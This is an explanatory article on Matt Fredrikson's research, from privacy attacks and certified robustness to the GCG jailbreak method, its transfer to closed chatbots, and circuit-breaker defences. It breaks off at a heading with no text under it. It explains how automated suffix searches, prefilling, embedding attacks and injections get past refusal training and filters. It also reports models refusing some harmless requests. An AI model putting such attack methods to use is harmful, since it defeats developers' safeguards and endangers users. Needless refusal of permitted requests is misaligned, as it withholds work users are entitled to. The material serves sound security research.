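# Matt Fredrikson on jailbreak attacks, circuit breakers and the robustness of language models

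## Who is Matt Fredrikson, and what did he show before language models?

Matt Fredrikson is a computer scientist who studies how machine learning systems behave when someone tries to make them fail. He is an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Gray Swan AI, a company that tests and protects AI systems. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him and Zico Kolter, the company's chief scientist, as co-founders. He earned a bachelor's degree at Duquesne University in 2007 and a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2015, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Matt Fredrikson*. A computer science bibliography, *Matt Fredrikson*, lists at least 100 papers by him from 2008 to 2025. Outside his field he is best known for a 2023 paper on GCG, an automated search for inputs that defeat a chatbot's safety training, and for a 2024 defence called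 circuit breakers. Andy Zou, the first author of both, was a doctoral student of Kolter and Fredrikson, according to MATS's *Andy Zou*.

Developers use refusal training, a form of fine-tuning, to teach language models to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are a newer kind of adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The classic case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice.

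How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can see. White-box attackers can see a model's weights and its gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Black-box attackers see only outputs. Researchers report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of test behaviours on which at least one attempt works. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success and the attacker gets fifty independent attempts at each behaviour, the first rate is 10% and the second is above 99%.

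### Running a model backwards

Fredrikson's early work was about privacy. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves them at risk of stroke, and too much causes bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for much of the difference in dose, so medical researchers have fitted models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, height and similar facts. They often publish the model but keep the patient records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) examined whether the published model reveals what the records contain.

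They used data from an international warfarin consortium, fitting a linear regression on 2,644 patients and testing on another 853. Their attacker wants to learn one patient's gene variant, and has the model, the patient's stable dose and some demographic facts. The attacker also has summary statistics that medical papers commonly print, such as the frequency of each gene variant and the typical size of the model's errors. The team called this model inversion because the attacker uses a model that predicts doses from genes to predict genes from doses.

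The attacker fills in each possible value of the secret, runs the model, and compares the predicted dose with the dose the patient really takes. The attacker then scores each value by multiplying its prior probability (how common the value is) by its fit (how probable the real dose would be, given the model's prediction), and picks the value with the highest score. Suppose a gene has two variants with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and fits of 0.1 and 0.3. The scores are 0.06 and 0.12, so the attacker picks the second variant even though it is rarer. If other facts about the patient are missing too, the attacker sums the scores over all their possible values. Fredrikson and colleagues showed that this rule minimises the expected number of wrong guesses for an attacker who has only this information and so treats the attributes as independent. It can do much worse when the attributes are strongly correlated.

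Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant is right 36% of the time. Inversion was right up to 58% of the time, about five percentage points less than a model the team trained directly on the patient data to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, neither inversion nor the directly trained model did better than always guessing the most common variant, which is right for about 75% of patients.

The attack was only about three points more accurate on patients in the training data than on patients outside it. So most of the 22-point gain on VKORC1 came from the pharmacological fact that this gene affects the dose, rather than from the model memorising patients, and the attack would work on any patient whose dose the attacker knew. Whether that counts as a leak from the training data is debatable, and Fredrikson came back to the question three years later.

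The usual remedy is differential privacy. A differentially private training method adds noise so that changing one person's record can alter the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The parameter ε is called the "privacy budget", and a smaller ε means more noise. With ε at 1 or below, attackers gained little by inverting the private regression models. At 5 and above, patients in the training data were again measurably easier to attack than others, and as ε neared 20, most of the protection was gone.

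To find out how the noise would affect patients, the team simulated a 90-day clinical trial with three arms. One gave virtual patients the standard fixed starting dose, another used the dose from the ordinary genetic model, and the third used the dose from a differentially private model. A physiological model then estimated how each patient's blood would respond. For ε up to 5, private dosing raised the risk of stroke, bleeding or death to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data and therefore leaks none. The private models only began to help patients at an ε of 20 or more. Because the study used simulated patients and the noise mechanisms of 2014, the figure of 1.26 does not predict the risk in a real clinic, but it does measure the effect of the noise in terms of harm to patients, which is what matters for a medical model. Fredrikson and his colleagues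 won the USENIX Security conference's best paper award for the study.

Trying every candidate value works for a gene with three variants but is hopeless for a photograph with some 10,000 pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart got around this in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* by using confidence scores, the numbers that many prediction services return along with an answer.

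They began with decision trees on BigML, a service where customers publish models for others to use. A decision tree classifies a person through a series of questions. One tree was trained on a survey that asked 553 Americans about their steak preferences and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on a national survey that asked about marital happiness and pornography. When black-box inversion indicated a "yes" to the sensitive question, it was right 86% of the time on the steak survey but only 39% on the national one. White-box access also revealed how many training records had followed each path through the tree. With those counts, every "yes" the attack produced was correct on both surveys.

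The white-box attack had perfect precision, meaning that everyone it identified as having answered "yes" had done so. But it found only 21% of the people who had answered "yes" on the steak survey, and 0.7% on the national one.

For faces, the team trained three kinds of neural network to recognise 40 people from a standard set of 400 photographs. The attacker knows a person's name and wants a picture of their face. The attack starts from a blank image and follows the gradient, changing the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in that name. On the simplest network this took 1.4 seconds. The team then showed the results to online workers, who had to pick the right person from five photographs or answer that the person was absent. The workers were right about 75% of the time for the simplest network, compared with just under 20% by chance. The paper also reports close to 95%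 for "skilled" workers, but it selected them partly for their accuracy on these same tasks, so the 75% figure is the better guide. The two more complex networks gave blurrier faces. Without white-box access, the attack on the simplest network still finished in about a minute, but attacks on the other two would have taken 50 to 80 days per face.

Two simple countermeasures worked. Rounding the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05 stopped the black-box face attack from producing a recognisable picture. For the steak survey, placing the sensitive question at the top of the decision tree reduced the inversion attack's accuracy to within a point of plain guessing, without making the tree less accurate. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried to adapt their attacks to these defences, so it is unclear how long either would hold against an attacker who knew about it.

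### Was this person in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who has a person's record tries to work out whether it was part of the training data. This is more basic information than a gene or a face, but it can do harm by itself. For example, if a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

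*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which Fredrikson co-wrote, sets this up as a game. A coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or the general population, and the attacker guesses which. The attacker's advantage is the share of training-set members correctly called members, minus the share of outsiders wrongly called members. Blind guessing scores 0. The paper scores inversion attacks similarly, by how much better the attacker does on members than on everyone else. This settles the point about warfarin, because whatever a model reveals about the whole population cancels out, leaving only the extra exposure of the people in the training data.

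The suspected cause of that exposure was overfitting, which means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. A very crude attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly, and that it wasn't if the model gets it wrong. Yeom and colleagues proved that this attack's advantage equals the gap between the classifier's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) trained an image classifier that was right on 99.6% of its training images and 66.4% of new ones, which gives the attack an advantage of about 0.33. Their classifier for handwritten digits scored 99.8% and 98.7%, which gives an advantage of about 0.01.

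So overfitting is enough to expose people, but it is not the only thing that can. Yeom and colleagues also built a rigged training procedure that uses a secret key to derive extra questions and answers from each training record and plant them in the model. Anyone with the key can ask the planted question for a given person and check the answer. The rigged model reveals membership almost perfectly, yet it performs almost as well on new data as an honestly trained one. The team built image classifiers this way and found very little loss of accuracy. The proof depends on a dishonest trainer, so it does not show how much honestly trained models leak. Still, it means that a small gap between accuracy on training data and on new data does not prove privacy.

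Klas Leino, then also at Carnegie Mellon, and Fredrikson looked for the same effect in honestly trained models. Their example is a face classifier whose training set held one photograph of Tony Blair against a bright pink background. The network labelled this photograph correctly, as it did other pictures of Blair, so its output did not reveal that the photograph was in the training set. But the network relied on the pink background to label it, whereas it relied on Blair's face to label new photographs. A white-box attacker can look for such quirks by comparing how the target model and similar models trained on other data use their features.

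On all the real datasets Leino and Fredrikson tested, including medical and financial records, the white-box attacks were more precise than the earlier black-box ones, typically by five points or more. Gains in overall accuracy were smaller and less consistent. They emphasized precision, arguing that confidently identifying even one person violates privacy. Their attack could do this even on some models whose accuracy gap was below two points. Large training sets made the attack much less effective. When all 48,841 records of a census dataset were used, its advantage fell below 4%.

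Yeom and colleagues also proved that differential privacy caps the attacker's advantage at e^ε − 1. When ε is 0.1, the cap is about 0.11, which is a strong guarantee. Once ε passes 0.7, the cap exceeds 1, the highest advantage possible, so it no longer limits the attacker. Some practitioners had hoped that larger values of ε would still give some protection. Leino and Fredrikson tested this at ε = 16, a value in real use, and found that their attack could do nearly as well as on an unprotected model.

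### Certified robustness

The countermeasures of 2015 worked against the attacks their inventors had tried, but that didn't show they would work against others. Defences against adversarial examples had the same problem, and researchers regularly broke them with new attacks designed to get around them. Certification avoids this problem by proving that no change to the input below a given size can alter the model's prediction, rather than testing the model against known attacks.

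In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) used a Lipschitz bound to prove when an attack cannot change a classifier's prediction. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The bound limits how fast the winner's lead over a rival can change as the input changes. The prediction is safe if its lead over every rival is larger than the attack size times the bound. If the lead is 2, the bound is 3 and the attack size is 0.5, the attacker can reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the prediction is certified. If the lead were only 1.2, the network would not give an answer.

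The new step was to build this check into the network as an extra output that means "cannot certify". That output always counts as wrong, so ordinary training pushes the network towards answers that are both correct and provably stable. The bound is global, meaning one number holds for all inputs. Earlier researchers had thought global bounds too loose to be useful, and for ordinary networks they are. A standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, had a bound above ten million, and training with the check reduced it to about 16.

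On CIFAR-10, the network was both correct and certified on 58.4% of test images, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with a firm guarantee. The certification covered attacks of size up to 36/255, or about 0.14, measured as the straight-line distance between two images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Making the network robust lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 77.0%, compared with 85.7% for the standard network. Randomised smoothing, a rival technique, certified more images (64.2%), but its guarantee is only probabilistic. It also took about ten hours to certify the test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the globally robust network.

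A proof holds only if the bound it uses is correct. Leino and colleagues estimated the bound with a fast iterative method that can give too low a value if it stops early. They accepted this during training but ran the method to convergence before certifying anything. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which builds on their approach, argues that the method is still not guaranteed to be sound. It presents a certifier that computes reliable bounds after training and is written in Dafny, a programming language with machine-checked proofs.

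Allowing the network to give no answer creates another weakness. An attacker who stays within the permitted distance cannot change a certified label, but can push an image into the region where the network gives no answer. The network makes no mistake, but its users lose an answer they would otherwise have had, which may be harmful in a system that has to respond, such as a driverless car. Fredrikson, Leino and others later studied this kind of attack.

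Size was the other obstacle, because certified networks stayed small and did poorly on ImageNet, a standard large photo collection. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect data without stretching it. Multiplying the bounds of many layers usually gives a uselessly large number, but here each layer's bound is 1 and so is the product. Their training method keeps the matrices orthogonal with little computation, which let them go up to two billion parameters. The largest network was 57.0% accurate on ImageNet and certified on 41.2% of images at an attack size of 36/255. The best earlier certified share was 37.6%, or 40.7% with extra synthetic training images. At an attack size of 1, the certified share rose from 14.2% to 22.4%.

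This is steady progress from a low base, and accuracy was still improving with size when Hu and colleagues stopped. But the guarantee covers only small numerical changes to an image. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, which can't be described as a small change of this kind.

### Fairness, explanation and logic

Fredrikson has also worked on fairness and explanation. With Anupam Datta he studied proxy discrimination, in which a model ignores a protected attribute such as race but relies on a stand-in for it, and use privacy, which limits what a system may do with sensitive information. With Emily Black he studied inconsistent predictions, where two nearly identical models give the same person different answers. Other papers covered bias amplification, in which a model's predictions are more lopsided than the data it learned from, and influence-directed explanations,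 which trace a prediction to the features that drove it. That technique revealed the pink background. He has also brought formal logic into neural networks, with self-correcting networks that repair outputs violating a stated safety rule, and with Learning Modulo Theories, which uses a logic solver as a layer of the network.

In each of these projects, Fredrikson and his co-authors first define what an attacker can see and do, then measure or prove what that attacker can achieve. The results hold only for that attacker. The warfarin figure applies to an attacker who knows the patient's dose, and a certificate applies to one who stays within the stated distance.

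## Why does he say safety training gives way to automated attacks?

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreak prompts by hand. Researchers could attack image classifiers automatically, but similar methods had largely failed on chatbots. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and watch how the output changes, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with nothing halfway between them. Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Fredrikson, overcame this obstacle in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), builds a suffix, a short and mostly nonsensical string that the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request.

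### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, since a model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. If the target were only a word of agreement, the suffix might produce it by changing the subject. An attacker could instead search for a suffix that produces one particular harmful answer, word for word, but many different answers would serve, and the suffix would fit only that request.

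The search works by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix)

Here p is the probability that the model gives that opening, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a change to the suffix raises p from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7, using natural logarithms.

With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token, which is too many to try at every step. GCG uses the model's gradients to shortlist the changes most likely to lower the loss. The gradients are only a rough guide, because they describe the effect of very small changes and replacing a token is a large one. So GCG runs the model on several hundred of the shortlisted changes, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeats. To get one suffix that works on many requests, the team added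 up the losses for all of them.

They tested the method on AdvBench, their own collection of harmful requests, and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. On Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, a single suffix optimised on 25 behaviours worked on 98% of 100 behaviours not used in the search. A suffix built the same way for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84%. AutoPrompt, an earlier and very similar search, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix and tests changes only there, while GCG considers every position at once.

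### From open models to closed ones

GCG needs white-box access, so it cannot run directly on a closed model such as ChatGPT. The team had not planned to attack closed models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, co-author Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the group was discussing its results on Meta's open model, and it worked. An attack transfers if researchers find it on one model and it also works on another.

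For the full transfer test, the team optimised suffixes on several open models at once and tried them on 388 behaviours. The table gives the share of these behaviours on which each closed model complied.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix, optimised on four open models | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
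| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The last column is for an attacker who can try again after a refusal. PaLM-2 was scored more leniently than the other models, because the team sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted the attack as a success if any reply complied.

A few months after the GCG paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, including Fredrikson, reported a similar effect in code in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023). They found that programs altered to fool a small code model, with no change to what the programs do, also misled GPT-4 21% of the time. Adding examples and instructions to the prompt cut this to 14%, and letting a language model write the defensive prompt cut it to 4%. The attacks were not adapted to these defences, so a determined attacker might do better.

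### The argument about safety training

Zou and colleagues concluded from these results that refusal training makes a language model less likely to produce the harmful material it learned from its original training text, but doesn't remove its ability to do so. They describe refusal training as "repair" of a model that can already generate harmful content, and cite a conjecture by other researchers that any training which makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves some prompt that brings it back.

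Attackers can find such prompts with an automated search. Developers mostly train models to resist tricks that people think of, but the search tries huge numbers of strings that no person would write. Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can develop an attack on a small open model and then use it on the closed one. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that this applies even to "a big trillion parameter closed-source model".

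The last part of the argument is that after a decade of work, nobody had made image classifiers fully robust to adversarial attacks. The paper says engineers almost never use the best defences, because they are slow, reduce accuracy and usually cover only a narrow kind of attack. One defence it cites is the certified network Fredrikson had built with Leino and Wang. On the website for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the team went further and suggested that the nature of deep learning may make such threats inevitable.

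The analogy with image classifiers is a reason to doubt that more refusal training will be enough, but it is not proof. A chatbot's developer has options that the designer of an image classifier may lack, such as checking the finished answer before the user sees it.

Fredrikson said that the direct harms from a chatbot producing toxic content "may not be especially severe". He worried that language models would come to run autonomous systems without human supervision, and that attackers would hijack them. "Right now, we simply don't have a convincing way to stop this," he said. He also told Metz (2023), who covered the paper for *The New York Times*, that people could use chatbots to spread disinformation.

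### The decision to publish

The team released its code along with the paper. Zou and colleagues argued that the method was simple, that similar techniques had already been published, and that any dedicated group would have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were circulating widely, so they thought publication would add little harm at first. They expected the risk to grow as models began to take actions on their own, and wanted people to understand it before then. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon that learning to mount such attacks "is often the first step in developing a strong defense".

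The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic beforehand, though Metz reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic heard about the methods in the same week that the paper came out. Advance notice normally gives a software company time to fix a flaw. Here the companies could block the suffixes they had seen, but no general fix existed, so a longer delay might not have achieved much more. The team also withheld some suffixes to limit misuse, a modest precaution since anyone with the code could make new ones. Kolter said, "You can create as many of these attacks as you want".

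OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that they were working on stronger protections. Somesh Jha, Fredrikson's co-author on model inversion, called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its safeguards.

### Weak points in the evidence

Claude 2 is the exception in the transfer results. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it in effect an imitation of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer better between a model and its imitation than between unrelated models. The 86.6% for GPT-3.5 may therefore be a poor guide to other targets, as Zou and colleagues acknowledged. They also noted that Claude's chat interface seemed to filter incoming text, and that they could get Claude 2 to comply in some cases by adding a manual step. That shows Claude 2 was not immune, but the attack was no longer fully automated.

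A longer search did not reliably help either. When the suffix was optimised on four open models, its transfer to closed models improved over the first half of the run and then declined, which suggests that it was starting to exploit quirks of those four models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer among 13 open models and found it inconsistent. Models that had only learned from example answers, such as Vicuna, were easy to attack, while models trained on preferences between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the search ran directly on them. Preference training is still not a dependable defence, because GCG reached an 84% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had also been trained this way.

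Individual suffixes also vary a great deal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Google model, each optimised on one behaviour. Most also worked on other requests, but a suffix only had to succeed on at least 2% of the requests tested to count.

Because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, a developer can try to filter them out by measuring perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), GCG had trouble finding suffixes that both worked and passed such a filter. But in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), a filter that perfectly separated ordinary prompts from the original suffixes failed once the attacker adapted to it and produced prompts with lower perplexity than natural ones.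 Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that filters can also block legitimate users, since code, web addresses and mathematics have high perplexity too.

Attack success rates also depend on what counts as success, because a reply can open by agreeing and still contain nothing harmful. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks in two ways. On a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 93.3% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but another model that judged their content rated only 62.6% harmful. Zou and colleagues used a stricter test than the absence of a refusal, but they did not require the instructions to be correct, so their figures measure how often the models complied more than how useful the answers were.

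### Do the suffixes still work?

Suffixes carried over from open models have become much less effective against closed ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves the search, reports 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SALSA* (2026) describes a generator that learns from successful suffixes and produces new ones. With 100 samples it reached a 45% success rate on GPT-4o, so older closed models are still vulnerable to a persistent attacker. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5. An outside content filter was running during those tests, so the zero doesn't show that GPT-5 itself would have refused every time.

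Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found a similar pattern for indirect prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads during a task. GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded in about 22–36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in only up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the gradient shortlist with random changes worked about as well, which suggests that for this task much of GCG's power comes from trying many candidates rather than from the gradients.

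Plain GCG often does badly in direct attacks on newer open models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a success rate of 5% on Llama-3-8B, against 77% on Mistral, and Tan and colleagues measured 4% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But Tan and colleagues ran a much smaller search than the original one, and better searches have repeatedly raised low scores. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), Hu, Yu and colleagues, including Fredrikson, beat the other attacks on seven of eight models and did so more efficiently than GCG. They reached 26.5% on a model specially trained to resist such attacks, where earlier searches of this type had scored close to zero.

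AI systems now improve these searches. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms that succeeded on up to 80% of test requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a guardrail model that checks whether other models' inputs and outputs are safe. The best earlier method reached 48%. The agents' best algorithm succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. A low success rate for standard GCG is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe.

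Attackers have also started using prompts that make sense to a human reader, which perplexity filters are not built to catch. Fredrikson worked on one such attack with researchers at Meta. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that it elicited 99.5% of a standard set of harmful behaviours from GPT-4o and 96.0% from Claude 3.5, compared with 12.5% and 3.0% for GCG. These rates are for an attacker who generates a thousand or more candidate prompts, and both targets are older models. Still, the results show that a model can resist nonsense suffixes almost completely and remain easy to jailbreak automatically.

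Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini had also co-written the GCG paper, which predicted that automated attacks would prove faster and more effective than manual ones. Two years later, they and their new co-authors called gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and wrote that expert humans routinely outperform the existing automated methods. The prediction about automation was premature, but the test results support the doubts about safety training.

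## Can a model be trained so that it cannot complete a harmful answer?

If a model can still produce harmful material after refusal training, a developer could try to disrupt that ability. Fredrikson and his collaborators tried to do this with a method called circuit breakers, which changes the model's representations, the patterns of numbers inside the network as it processes text. The method trains the model so that its internal processing is disrupted once it starts to produce a harmful answer.

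### Reading and steering a model from the inside

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) laid the groundwork in *Representation Engineering*. They argued that concepts such as honesty correspond to directions in a model's representations, and that researchers can find and use these directions without tracing individual neurons. Fredrikson is nineteenth of the 21 authors, and computer scientists usually list senior researchers near the end.

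To find a direction for honesty, the team ran a chat model on the same statements twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the model's representations at each token and subtracted one set from the other, which cancels most of what the two runs share, such as the topic. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the differences varied most. To score new text, they took the dot product of its representation with this direction. The score distinguished honest from dishonest runs on unseen statements more than 90% of the time.

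Such a score might correlate with honesty without affecting it. To check, the team added the direction to the model's representations while it was answering, and the model switched from false answers to true ones. When they subtracted the direction, the model gave a false answer about the world's highest mountain. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the best version of this method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-13B-Chat from 35.9% to 54.0%. That version computes a new direction for every question and more than triples the computation. Another version, which builds the change into the model through fine-tuning, needs less computation and reached 47.5%.

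The directions were imprecise. A detector for immorality also reacted to "use the gun" in harmless text, which suggested to Zou and colleagues that it might not reliably detect intent.

### How circuit breakers work

A year later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) turned these ideas into a defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Fredrikson, one of ten authors, did this work at Gray Swan.

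The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, which already refused many harmful requests, the team added examples of proper refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing. They also removed the request from some harmful examples, because it might trigger a refusal and the training would then never reach the representations it is supposed to disrupt.

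The team keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Both process the same text, and the training compares their representations at two of the network's layers. On harmful text it reduces the rerouting loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new representations)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old representation is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. If training turns the new one to (0, 1), the loss falls to 0. Turning it further would make the similarity negative, but the formula counts negative values as zero, so the loss would stay at 0.

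On ordinary text, the training reduces the retain loss, which is the distance between the old and new representations. A move from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) gives a retain loss of about 0.89, and the loss is zero only if the representation doesn't change. The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting and retain losses. At first all the weight is on rerouting, and it shifts gradually until both losses count equally. According to Zou and colleagues, the training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

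If an attacker gets the trained model to begin a harmful answer, the model's representations no longer lead to the rest of that answer, and the text often turns into gibberish. GCG exploits a model's tendency to keep answering after it opens by agreeing to the request, and this training counters that tendency.

Zou and colleagues expected their method to protect against attacks they had never seen, for two reasons. First, they assumed that the representation behind a harmful answer is the same whatever prompt produced it, so a developer would need examples only of harmful answers, not of the many prompts that might elicit them. Second, a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control at every step, and each step is another chance to interrupt the answer. Later experiments contradicted the assumption that the prompt makes no difference to the representation.

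### The original results

The team tested the method on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful behaviours and attacks. Each percentage in the table is the share of test behaviours on which the model complied. The average covers nine attacks and the plain request. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. MT-Bench measures general ability on a scale up to 10.

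| Model and training | Average | GCG | Prefilling | Altered embeddings | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 76.7% | 88.7% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, adversarial training | 31.7% | 7.8% | 46.9% | 46.3% | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 4.9% | 15.7% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 38.1% | 44.5% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 8.00 |
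| Cygnet | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 8.21 |

Cygnet, Gray Swan's version of Llama-3-8B, combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Altering the embeddings was the only attack in the test that ever worked on it.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. The Mistral model in the table was trained against GCG, and it resisted GCG slightly better than the circuit breaker model but did far worse on average, as expected of a defence fitted to one attack. Its low MT-Bench score is harder to interpret, because this model had learned only from example answers and its other training may also have been weaker.

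Circuit breakers barely affected MT-Bench scores, but they made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 500 harmless requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

The protection also depended on which harms the training covered, so developers still have to anticipate harms even if they don't have to anticipate attacks. When the team trained models on one category of harm at a time, each model resisted requests in that category well, and resisted requests in other categories better the more similar they were to it. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalized better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

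The team also tried a simpler alternative, a small classifier that monitors the representations and stops the reply if they look harmful. On five of the tests, the better of two such classifiers let through an average of 6.8% of attacks on Llama-3, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. On Mistral the figures were 14.3% and 11.2%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier, so it might do worse against someone who did.

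The team also tested circuit breakers on a model that accepts images, using pictures altered to make it comply with harmful requests. Circuit breakers cut compliance by 84% relative to the original model, and scores on two general tests stayed within 0.5% of the original. A prompt telling the model to avoid harmful replies gave no real protection against the altered images. Zou and colleagues made clear that circuit breakers do not solve the older problem of image classifiers being fooled. A label such as "cat" or "dog" is not harmful in itself, so the circuit breaker has nothing to interrupt.

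To test agents, they wrote 100 requests that would lead to harmful actions, such as fraud or harassment, through software tools. In the harder version of the test, the attacker forced the model to begin its reply with the tool's name. Circuit breakers reduced compliance in that version by 84% and 83% relative to the two baselines, and the model remained about as good at using tools for ordinary tasks.

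In the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *Alignment and Control with Representation Engineering*, Fredrikson concluded from this line of work that robust safety in generative models "may be an attainable goal". But unlike his certified image classifiers, circuit breakers come with no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is limited to the attacks that people have tried.

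### Altered embeddings

The first challenge came within weeks, in Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024). It used an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. GCG has to choose from existing tokens, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can change the embeddings directly and create inputs that no typed text could produce. The original team had used a version of this attack. Schwinn and Geisler replaced its optimisation method, started the search from a more sensible point, and sampled 20 replies per request during the attack.

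The success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3. The 100% figures count a request as a success if at least one of the 20 replies was harmful, so some of the increase comes from having more tries. The rates with only the first two changes, 57.2% and 51.7%, are a fairer comparison with the original figures and still a large increase.

Schwinn and Geisler added that the same attack worked every time on three other models, so the weakness is not unique to circuit breakers. They said the threat matters mostly for open models, since the developers of closed ones don't let users supply embeddings. Zou and colleagues had already called it "an unrealistically strong threat model", which is a reasonable defence of circuit breakers in a closed model. But they had also presented their results on this attack as evidence that the method works under worst-case assumptions,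 and that evidence is no longer valid.

### Human testers and long conversations

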